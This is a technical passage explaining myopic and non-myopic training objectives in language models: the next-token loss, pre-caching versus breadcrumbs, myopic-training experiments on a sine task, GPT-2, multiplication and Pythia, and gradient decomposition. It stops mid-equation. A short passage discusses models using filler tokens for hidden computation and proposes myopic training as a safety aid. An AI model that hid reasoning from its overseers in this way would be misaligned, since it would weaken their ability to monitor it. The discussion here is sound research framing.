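# Myopic and Non-Myopic Training Objectives in Language Models, and How They Shape Internal Representations

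## Next-token training and three meanings of "myopic"

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train nearly all of them with next-token prediction (NTP). The network processes text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece, or token, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers often call this objective myopic because its horizon, the number of steps from the current position to the target, is only one. Other objectives have longer horizons. Some have several future tokens as targets, and some give one reward for a whole answer. A longer horizon might change what a network outputs, what it computes to get there, or both.

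### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they are usually made by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the method on the string abcababc. The method replaces the most frequent pair, ab, with a new symbol, d, which gives dcddc. It then replaces dc with e, which gives ede. On a large body of English text, it produces a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

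A learned table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network (in most current language models, a transformer) then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position in the text and one layer is a hidden state. Each layer does two things. Attention gives position $t$ a weighted average of information from position $t$ and the positions before it, with weights that depend on the hidden states themselves. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both operations use the same parameters at every position. Attention is the only path by which information moves between positions, and a mask stops it from carrying anything back from later text. So the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $k$ has the form

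$$h_t^{(k)} = F_k\big(h_1^{(k-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(k-1)}\big).$$

After the last layer, $L$, the network takes the product of the final hidden state with an output vector $g_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, and turns these scores, the logits, into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\exp\big(h_t^{(L)} \cdot g_y\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(h_t^{(L)} \cdot g_{y'}\big)}.$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Attention at layer $k$ reads hidden states from layer $k-1$, so no later position reads the final hidden state $h_t^{(L)}$. Position $t$ passes information to later positions only through its hidden states in lower layers.

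### The next-token loss and the chain rule

Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when predictions are bad. For a text of $T$ tokens the next-token loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}).$$

A term is 0 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

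Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the text before each target always comes from the training data, even where the model would have written something else. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes this from generation, where the trained model samples a token, appends it to its own input and continues from there, even if the token was a mistake.

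The chain rule of probability supplies the standard defence of next-token training. It factors the probability $P$ of any text exactly into next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}).$$

Baptista and colleagues carry this over to training. They measure the distance between the true distribution over whole texts and the model's distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Factoring both distributions splits it into a sum:

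$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{1:t-1}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t-1})\big) \Big].$$

No term can be negative, so the total is zero exactly when every next-token prediction is right, for every beginning that can occur. On average over texts, the next-token loss differs from this sum only by a constant. A perfect next-token predictor is therefore a perfect model of whole texts, and its next-token predictions determine its predictions further ahead. For example, the probability of a given token two steps ahead is the sum, over every token that could come in between, of that token's probability times the probability of the target after it. An objective that also scores the token two steps ahead has the same ideal output.

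Real models have limited size and data, and gradient steps have to find their parameters. One familiar worry is that errors accumulate as a model generates text. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not consider this a fundamental problem, because such a model may have learned a good plan and only make mistakes in carrying it out, and a procedure that checks and backtracks could recover the plan. They object instead that teacher forcing supplies the earlier part of the correct answer as input during training, and the later part is often easy to derive from that without solving the problem. On a simple path-finding puzzle, transformers trained this way never became accurate next-token predictors, although the chain rule guarantees that an accurate one exists. A longer horizon can therefore affect which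 predictor training finds, and that predictor's internal representations, even though the ideal output stays the same.

### A myopic loss, a myopic computation, a myopic behaviour

Writers apply the word "myopic" to three things, and an ordinary language model does not have all three properties.

A loss is myopic if each of its terms scores a single token one step ahead. The next-token loss is myopic by construction.

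A computation is myopic if the hidden states at a position serve only the prediction made at that position. Ordinary training does not enforce this. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) write the gradient as a sum over pairs of positions $i \le j$, where each term measures how the loss at $j$ depends on the parameters as used at $i$. The terms with $i < j$ exist because attention at $j$ reads hidden states at $i$, and they push the computation at $i$ towards whatever helps later predictions. Wu and colleagues call this result pre-caching, and they call training with those terms blocked myopic training. Both kinds of training use the same sum of next-token losses.

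A model's behaviour is myopic if the model never gives up accuracy on the next token to gain accuracy on later ones. This is the hardest of the three meanings to define precisely.

None of the three meanings implies that a model ignores the future. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is an article, which depends on the noun after it. The probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations in which the word after the article starts with a vowel sound. If "an accountant" has probability 0.8, "an auditor" 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" 0.1, then "an" should get 0.9. A model with no information about the coming noun could do no better than the general frequency of "a" and "an" in English. The myopic loss therefore rewards working out "accountant" one token early, and this computation also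 counts as myopic because it helps predict the article.

Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". It doesn't need that information to predict the next token, "is", so the information is useful only for a later prediction. If training put it there because of that later prediction, the computation at "Texas" is not myopic.

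### Testing GPT-3 for non-myopic behaviour

In late 2022 two researchers posted a behavioural test for myopia on a forum for AI-safety research. They called a model non-myopic if it accepts a higher loss on the next token to lower the loss over several tokens. Their prompts told a model to pick one of two statements, labelled A and B, with equal probability. One statement was toxic or false and the other was harmless. The researchers looked only at the label, which was the first token of the answer. Over more than 1,000 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions) shifted probability away from the label of the bad statement. The untuned GPT-3 models gave the two labels nearly equal probability, and so did the tuned models on control prompts.

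The experimenters first interpreted this as non-myopia because the label is harmless in itself and only the text after it is bad. They later withdrew that interpretation, since a model could give A a low probability simply because A appears beside offensive words in the prompt. Their notes suggest another explanation. OpenAI had tuned most of these models without reinforcement learning, using supervised training on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had given top marks. This is still next-token prediction, but on selected text, where labels that lead into offensive statements are rare. An accurate next-token predictor therefore gives such a label a low probability without sacrificing accuracy on the label itself.

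One commenter turned this into a general objection. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, and the log loss is proper. If a model minimises a proper loss on the next token alone, its best output is $P(x_n \mid x_{1:n-1})$. If it minimises a proper loss on the next $m$ tokens together, its best output is their joint probability, and by the chain rule the first factor of that is also $P(x_n \mid x_{1:n-1})$. The greedy and far-sighted predictors therefore agree on the next token, so there is no trade-off for a behavioural test to detect.

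The same argument counts against a second test that the experimenters proposed. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, and an odd symbol follows it once, then a very long run of the letter a, which is trivial to predict. They suggested that a non-myopic model would favour the odd symbol to reach the easy text after it. But under teacher forcing, the model's predictions don't change the training text that follows. Raising the symbol's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 would add about 0.69 to the average loss after "this" without reducing the loss on later text.

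Another participant gave GPT-3 a description of an orange predator from India and found that it preferred "a" as the next word, which fits "tiger". When the description was of a clever orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 split almost evenly between "a" and "an", and wrote "orangutan" after either. He took the shift as evidence that GPT-3 inferred the animal in order to choose the article, and was therefore not myopic. The experimenters agreed that GPT-3 inferred the animal, but replied that doing so helped it predict the next token, which was still myopic by their definition. The two sides meant different things by "myopic", so the data could not settle their disagreement.

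The proper-loss argument holds at the optimum, but it doesn't rule out two effects. One is a trade-off in a model of limited size, which Caspar Oesterheld illustrated with a toy model in a comment on a 2023 forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus. The data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$. A component $f$ turns $x$ into an internal vector, $g_1$ predicts $z_1$ from that vector, and $g_2$ predicts $z_2$ from the vector and the true $z_1$. Training fits $g_1$ to $z_1$ alone, though $g_1$ will learn to work out $z_2$ if $z_1$ depends on it, as an article depends on its noun. The shared component $f$ affects both losses. If $f$ is too small to support both predictions fully, training gives up some accuracy on $z_1$ to improve accuracy on $z_2$. The myopic-training experiments are meant to measure how large this effect is in real models.

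The other remaining meaning concerns steering, that is, choosing a token because of what it will lead to. In Oesterheld's model, training doesn't push $f$ to bias the guess of $z_1$ to make $z_2$ easier, because $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ whatever the guess was. The post itself, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), calls this consequence-blindness. The training text exists before the model predicts anything, so no prediction can change what comes next. The property weakens once training data include the model's own output, and it fails outright in reinforcement learning. Baptista and colleagues note that the pretraining loss needs only existing text, whereas the reinforcement-learning objective requires sampling texts from the model during training. In reinforcement learning, an early token changes what follows and what reward the answer earns, and giving up likelihood now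 for a better result later has a definite meaning.

### Objectives with a longer horizon

Apart from the next-token loss, which most of them keep as one component, the objectives that researchers have tried fall into a few families.

- Multi-token prediction (MTP) adds extra outputs that predict tokens two or more steps ahead from the same hidden state, and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a weighted average of the extra losses joins the next-token loss.
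- A related method in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hides the entire rest of the text and scores a prediction for every hidden token; scoring only the first of them gives back next-token prediction.
- Next-latent prediction (NextLat), which Teoh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trains a hidden state so that, together with the next token, it predicts the next hidden state.
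- *LightMTP* (2026) also takes the model's own future hidden states as targets, through a small extra output that adds at most 1% to the parameters.
- In future summary prediction, the proposal of Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, an extra output predicts a compact representation of the text to come.
- *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists two further variants, one that predicts the relative order of upcoming tokens and one that predicts a concept spanning several tokens.
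- Reinforcement learning attaches a reward to a whole answer that the model wrote, often with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different internals

Comparing these objectives only by their next-token loss would miss much of what they do. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) defines a feature as a direction in the hidden state. Projecting the hidden state onto that direction gives a number that tracks some property of the text, such as which piece occupies a square in a board game. A feature is next-token-useless at a position if some optimal next-token predictor does without it there. In Othello, for example, the feature for a square is next-token-useless when that square has no bearing on which moves are legal now. Two optimal predictors can therefore give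 identical next-token probabilities even if only one of them represents that square.

Researchers usually find features with a probe, a small and often linear model trained to predict a property from frozen hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not why it is there or whether the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen describe one model that always outputs the same token and another that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of either model's future tokens, though neither task requires planning. Wu and colleagues also warn that a flexible probe may compute the property itself from simpler information.

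An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden state. The experimenter changes the hidden state while the model runs, for instance by setting a feature to zero, multiplying it, or pasting in the hidden state from a different prompt, and checks whether the output changes. Probes and interventions can give different results on the same models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyming couplets in three model families. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, but pasting in hidden states at that point clearly redirected the rhyme in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. Probe results thus give little evidence about which tokens the training signal came from, and interventions on the finished model don't settle that either, so answering it requires experiments on training itself.

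*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about how far a model's outputs constrain its final hidden states. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every token after every text, and if their final hidden states and output vectors span the whole space available, then the final hidden states of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A linear probe that works on one therefore has an equivalent on the other. The theorem covers only the final layer, which no later position reads. Information for later tokens has to pass through the lower layers, where models with equal outputs can differ much more.

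Two separately trained models also never match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not limit how different their final hidden states can be. In the proof, the second model permutes the output vectors among the tokens and moves its hidden states so that each one still points towards the right token's output vector. As the output vectors grow longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same token, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. The hidden states don't change, and no linear map relates one model's to the other's.

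The follow-up *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions that rule out such cases. If every token always gets at least probability $\tau$, then the squared distance between the two models' logits is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times their KL divergence, and close logits guarantee similar hidden states. But $\tau$ cannot exceed one over the vocabulary size. With 10,000 tokens the multiplier is already above three million, so the bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic gap between two language models. The same problem appeared in image classifiers. Small models trained to match a larger model's probabilities under the KL divergence lost concepts that a linear probe could read from the larger model, while those trained to match its logits kept more of them.

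## Experiments that remove the training signal from later tokens

Wu and colleagues trained models without the part of the gradient that carries later tokens' losses back to earlier positions, and compared them with ordinarily trained models of the same design. The models trained without this gradient failed almost completely on an artificial task. On natural text, a small model trained this way lost little performance. Larger models lost more, but the evidence for this comes from a weaker experiment.

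### The six gradient terms of a three-token text

A transformer applies the same parameters $\theta$ at every position, which hides where each part of the gradient comes from. Wu and colleagues therefore imagine that every position has its own copy, $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$, and set the copies equal again at the end. Take a text of three tokens with a prediction after each one, and call the losses $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$. Attention only reads backwards, so $\ell_1$ depends on $\theta_1$ alone, $\ell_2$ on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $\ell_3$ on all three. The gradient of the total loss then has six terms:

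$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3}_{\text{each position's own loss}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3}_{\text{a later position's loss}}.$$

*Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens* (2024), a forum post that Wilson Wu reviewed in draft, explains that the term $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ measures how the third loss responds when the parameters change slightly in the computation at position 1 but stay the same at positions 2 and 3.

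The first three terms are called diagonal and the last three off-diagonal, after their places in a grid of positions against losses. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal terms, but the off-diagonal terms don't necessarily dominate, since most of them may be tiny. Wu and colleagues measured both groups for Pythia-410M, a public model with released training checkpoints, and found that the diagonal part of the gradient was consistently larger. This doesn't settle how much each part shaped the model, because a small gradient component that keeps its direction over many steps can still move the parameters a long way.

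Later positions use information from earlier hidden states, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why it is there. In pre-caching, the off-diagonal terms put it there even though it doesn't help the earlier position. With breadcrumbs, the features that best help the current prediction are also the ones later positions need, so the diagonal terms are enough to produce them. For example, when a model works out the upcoming noun to choose between "a" and "an", that information is a breadcrumb for the position that predicts the noun.

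### Where myopic training stops the gradient

In each layer, attention at position $j$ compares a query, computed from that position's own hidden state, with a key from every position $i \le j$. The better the match, the more weight the value from position $i$ receives in the output:

$$y_j = \frac{1}{Z_j}\sum_{i \le j} e^{q_j \cdot k_i}\, v_i, \qquad k_i = h_i W_K, \quad v_i = h_i W_V.$$

Here $Z_j$ makes the weights add up to one, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The off-diagonal terms reach position $i$ through $k_i$ and $v_i$, which depend on $h_i$ and therefore on everything position $i$ computed in lower layers.

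For every $i < j$, myopic training replaces $h_i$ with a detached copy, which has the same values but is treated as a constant during training. For given parameters, this changes the gradient but not the network's outputs. The detaching happens before the multiplication by $W_K$ and $W_V$, so the loss at $j$ still adjusts those two matrices, which Wu and colleagues count as part of the computation at $j$, where the reading takes place. A myopically trained model can therefore learn what to read from earlier hidden states, but no later loss can change what the earlier positions compute.

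Where the gradient is cut may affect the results. Rofin and colleagues, who trained tiny models on children's stories, describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values, so $W_K$ and $W_V$ learn only from each position's attention to itself. Their myopic models had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary ones, a much larger gap than GPT-2's. Part of the gap may arise because this cut makes the models worse at using earlier tokens, though the models were also much smaller than GPT-2 and the data simpler.

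The same modified attention can take its past keys and values from other sources. If they are all zero, the model has access only to the current token, and Wu and colleagues use this "transformer bigram" as a baseline. If they come from a separate, ordinarily trained model whose weights are frozen, the model being trained is locally myopic. It uses all its computation for the current prediction and gets its information about earlier tokens from the frozen model.

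### What the myopia gap and the local myopia bonus measure

A definition of myopia for a model with shared parameters has to keep the past fixed. Write $\ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$ for the loss at position $i$ when earlier positions used parameters $\tilde\theta$ and position $i$ itself uses $\theta$. The parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta).$$

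In words, given the past the model has produced, no other parameters would make better next-token predictions, summed over positions. If $\theta$ also varied at the earlier positions, the minimum would favour parameters that produce a past useful for later predictions, which would defeat the purpose.

The myopia gap is the lowest loss any myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. It depends on both the architecture and the dataset. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic model, provided that the loss is smooth and strongly convex and depends more on the parameters used at the present position than on those used earlier. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem motivates the procedure but does not guarantee its result. In practice, the experimenters estimate the gap by training one model with the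 off-diagonal terms and one without, then subtracting the first model's loss from the second's.

The gap compares the best models of two kinds, which leaves open how much any particular model pre-caches. For that, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus of a trained model with parameters $\theta^*$:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big).$$

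This is the largest improvement possible at the present position if that position uses new parameters and the original model still computes the past. The locally myopic model provides an estimate, which is more likely to be too low than too high because the definition takes a maximum and a training run may miss the best parameters.

A model can have a small myopia gap even if it devotes a lot of its computation to pre-caching, because the gap measures only the net benefit. Wu and colleagues split the gap into what a myopic model gains at present positions by ignoring the future and what it loses at later positions for lack of preparation. Suppose pre-caching raises a model's loss by 0.30 on present predictions and lowers it by 0.42 on later ones. The gap is 0.12, the same as if pre-caching raised the loss by 0.01 and lowered it by 0.13.

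The bonus can also fail to detect pre-caching. It measures how much pre-caching worsens the present prediction, so it stays near zero when pre-caching uses only spare capacity. The first experiment contains an extreme case of this.

### The sine task

Wu and colleagues designed a task in which preparation is useless now and valuable later. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number $x_n$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

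$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n.$$

The answer $y_n$ is $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers $x$ when it is on. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is never used to compute $y_n$, but it may be used at up to ten later positions.

The models had only two layers, and they could do the task in two ways. With pre-caching, every position computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer, regardless of its own switch value, and in the second layer it reads the ten earlier sines and adds them up. Without pre-caching, a position reads the ten raw numbers in its second layer and has to compute ten sines and their sum in the one remaining feed-forward network. Wu and colleagues expected the second method to do much worse for the same number of parameters, because a single layer has to compute a function of ten variables.

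They trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. The table shows the test loss divided by $p$ and the chance that no later position needs a given sine, which is $(1-p)^{10}$ for a position followed by at least ten others.

| $p$ | Chance that a sine is never needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
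| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, which is also the myopic model's loss at $p = 1$. At the other values of $p$, the myopic models did slightly better, and correlations between their individual neurons and the inputs suggest that they use a crude version of the second method. Longer training probably would not have helped. In a reply quoted in *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens*, one of the experimenters reported that the ordinary model's loss was flat at about zero for most of the run, while the myopic model's loss stayed at its starting level throughout.

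The experimenters then fitted linear probes to the ordinary models' hidden states. The factor of 10 makes the sine oscillate so fast that its correlation with $x_n$ is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe could not have computed it from $x_n$. Before the first layer, the hidden state at position $n$ correlated only with $x_n$. After the first layer, it correlated with $\sin(10x_n)$ but with none of the earlier sines. After the second, it correlated with all ten earlier sines along a single direction, where one would expect to find their sum. Each step matches the pre-caching method.

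Pre-caching also appeared at $p = 0.01$, where nine times out of ten no later position uses the sine. Gradient descent can learn a computation that lowers the loss on average, even if it doesn't help in every text, and the ordinary model had spare capacity.

The sine task is also the extreme case for the local myopia bonus. At $p = 0.3$, the model pre-caches at every position, but its bonus is practically zero. The bonus cannot exceed the model's total loss, because a loss cannot fall below zero, and that total is 0.0030 on the table's scale.

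The task also favors pre-caching because the sine is useless for the present prediction at every position. In natural text, a feature that is useless at one position is often useful at another, and because all positions share parameters, the weights that compute it where it helps will also compute it where it doesn't. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. It can give a myopically trained language model a useful feature without any off-diagonal gradient, but the sine task rules it out by construction.

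### GPT-2 on natural text

For their natural-language experiments, Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, from random initialisation. Training made one pass through 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, with every sequence cut to 64 tokens. They then measured the loss on held-out text.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
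| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (past from the frozen ordinary model) | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram (no access to the past) | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, which means the myopic model gives the correct next token about 11% less probability on average (a geometric mean). The estimated local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to the past lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that improvement. On this basis Wu and colleagues favour the breadcrumbs explanation for small language models, in which hidden states are useful to later positions mostly because they are useful to the present one.

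Nearly any increase in loss looks small next to that of the bigram model, though, because that model sees no earlier context. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) allows another comparison. It reports results for ordinary transformers of several sizes trained on the same web text, where going from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.21. The data and text lengths differ from those of the GPT-2 test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that removing the off-diagonal signal raises the loss of a model of this size by more than half as much as nearly tripling its parameters would lower it.

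The local myopia bonus is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that any pre-caching GPT-2 did under ordinary training barely worsened its next-token predictions. Given the sine task results, it is not evidence that the model did little pre-caching.

Some trade-off is still visible when the loss is broken down by position. On a 100,000-token sample of books, the ordinary model had an average loss of 4.67 and the myopic model 4.77, but the myopic model was better at the start of each window and fell behind as the past grew longer. Wu and colleagues argue that the myopic model does better early on because it uses all its computation to predict the next token, and worse later because its earlier positions prepared nothing for later ones. Caspar Oesterheld's toy model of a shared component predicts this pattern when the component is too small to fully serve both the next prediction and later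 ones.

It also makes text length important. The myopic model's disadvantage grows with the number of earlier positions, and these texts had at most 64 tokens, whereas current models read thousands. The gap could be larger on longer texts, but the GPT-2 runs cannot show by how much.

The amount of training is a second limitation. One pass over 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens is at most 294 million tokens, or about 2.4 per parameter. Monea and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that an efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. In pre-caching, a computation at an early position and a later attention step that reads its result must develop together, so pre-caching may take longer to appear than features that improve predictions immediately.

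### Multiplication and filler tokens

Whole-number multiplication is an intermediate case between the sine task and natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote each number with one token per digit, least significant digit first, and padded it with zeros to a fixed length. With four-digit padding, the input for 73 × 45 would be 3 7 0 0 \* 5 4 0 0 and the correct output would be 5 8 2 3 0 0 0 0. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

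Both models were right nearly every time when one factor had no more than three digits. With a four-digit first factor and an eight-digit second one, the ordinary model got 99% right, compared with 26% for the myopic model. With seven and four digits, the ordinary model got 96% right and the myopic model 60%. The off-diagonal signal therefore let the network solve harder problems, but neither model could multiply two eight-digit numbers.

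Wu and colleagues ran a more direct test by training both kinds of model on factors of at most five digits, padded to either five or ten. With padding to ten, the last five tokens of each factor are always zeros. Predicting them takes no work, so a model could use those positions to work on the product, but only an off-diagonal term can reward it for doing so. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding and reached 99% on products of two five-digit numbers. The myopic model did worse, falling from 39% to 5% on the same products.

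The myopic model wasn't rewarded for work at the zeros, which explains why it didn't gain from them but not why its accuracy fell so much. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input makes it harder for attention to find the digits that matter. This difficulty affects both models, so the accuracy figures understate how much the ordinary model gained from the extra positions.

Much larger models trained in the ordinary way show something similar. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two public models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, solve some fact-combining and arithmetic problems more often when meaningless tokens such as dots come before the answer. The hidden states at the dots carry intermediate results, and the answer depends on them. But the computation there resembles what the model otherwise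 does in one pass at the answer position, so it may have arisen through shared parameters, without a training signal aimed specifically at filler positions.

If myopic training reduced performance only slightly, it might be worth using for safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model would be easier to understand if all its computation helped predict the next token, and the multiplication test indicates that such a model might be unable to use filler tokens for hidden computation. These safety benefits would be limited, because circuit sharing would still produce features that are useless at a given position, and a myopic model would still work out later words whenever they affect the next token.

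### Whether the gap grows with model size

To see whether GPT-2 was too small, Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the myopic and ordinary versions grew with model size. Scores on several language benchmarks showed the same trend. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models.

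The experimenters started from public checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. They fine-tuned each one on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once with the full gradient and once with the myopic one. They explain that the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. It held 640 million tokens, about a quarter of a token per parameter for the largest model.

Starting from an ordinary checkpoint can bias the measured gap in either direction. The checkpoint already has pre-caching features from its original training, and myopic fine-tuning stops rewarding them but doesn't directly remove them. Any that survive make the gap too small. But later positions depend on these features, and fine-tuning may damage them before the model learns to do without them, which would make the gap too large. This disruption could grow with model size even if the largest models ultimately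 depend on pre-caching no more than smaller ones.

The training settings also changed with model size. The smallest models processed 512 sequences per update and the largest 64, so the largest made about eight times as many updates, at a fifth of the learning rate. The myopic and ordinary runs had the same settings within each size, but the trend across sizes mixes the effect of size with the effects of more updates and a lower learning rate.

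Equal training may also be unfair to the myopic version. A reader of *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens* raised this, and one of the experimenters replied that any unfairness should only hurt the myopic model, which makes the small gap in GPT-2 more convincing. That reasoning is sound for GPT-2, but the same unfairness would weaken the evidence for Pythia, where the claim depends on the gap being large.

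Monea and colleagues came closer to a clean test of scale, although they did not rerun myopic training. They split the gradient in the same way, into a part from each position's own loss and a part from later losses, and hypothesise that the two compete for space when one hidden state has to serve both. They insert a dummy token after every real token and predict the next token there. Later positions can read the dummy's keys and values only for the next 64 tokens, but can always read those of real tokens. The hidden states at real tokens can then specialise in supplying later positions. The off-diagonal signal remains, but most of it now falls on hidden states that do not make the prediction.

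Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes from random initialisation on texts of 4,096 tokens, with 20 billion tokens per run. The separated design had a lower loss at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.68 billion. They expect the advantage to keep growing in larger models.

However, the separated design also adds a computation step per token and uses nearly twice the computation in larger models. One control model isolates the effect of this extra computation. It has the same dummy tokens and the same amount of computation, but the two roles remain mixed because the dummy's hidden states are used for the prediction and also stay available to later positions.

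| Parameters | Standard | Extra step, roles mixed | Extra step, roles separated | Gain from separation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.021 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.020 |

The gain from separation alone stays at about 0.02 across a thirty-fold range of sizes. Almost all the growth comes from the extra step, which helps larger models more. Each figure comes from a single run, except in one check at 131 million parameters, which used three random seeds and half the data. That check confirmed that the separated design beat the control. The largest model was also undertrained for its size. Still, there is no sign in these results that the two roles compete more strongly in larger models, at least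 up to 1.68 billion parameters.

This flat 0.02, like the local myopia bonus of 0.02 in GPT-2, estimates how much the current prediction worsens because its hidden state also holds preparation for later ones. It is weaker evidence about how much this pre-caching helps the later predictions. That benefit could still grow with model size, as the Pythia runs suggest, while the harm to the current prediction stays flat. Testing this would require myopic and ordinary training from random initialisation at several model sizes, on long texts.

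Hanna and Ameisen provide a different kind of evidence for growth. They found that planning ability rises with size in Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if the planned word influences an earlier one, as "accountant" influences "an". The diagonal terms alone could train this kind of planning, so larger models could plan better without any increase in pre-caching.

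## Experiments that trace a feature to the training signal that built it

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model, so it can't show why a particular feature exists. A hidden state might track the colour of a disc on an Othello board because the colour helps predict the next move, because a later position needs it, or because the same weights compute it at another position where it helps. To tell these cases apart, Rofin and colleagues split every training step into three parts and measure how far each part moves a feature towards its form in the finished model.

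These experiments focus mainly on next-token-useless features, which some optimal next-token predictor could do without. Whether a feature is useful depends on the position. Tracking an open bracket doesn't help in the middle of a long word whose remaining letters are certain, but it helps at the end of the word, where the bracket may close. If a model also represents the open bracket in the middle of the word, the feature is useless there and needs explaining.

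### Direct, pre-cached and shared signals

Take the hidden state $h$ at one position $i$ and one layer $k$. The parameters affect the loss along many paths through the network, and only some of those paths run through $h$. To separate them, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with $h$ detached. Write $L_j$ for the loss of the prediction made at position $j$, and $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the same loss with $h$ detached ("sg" stands for stop-gradient). The gradient then has three parts:

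$$\begin{aligned}
G_{\text{direct}} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}} \\
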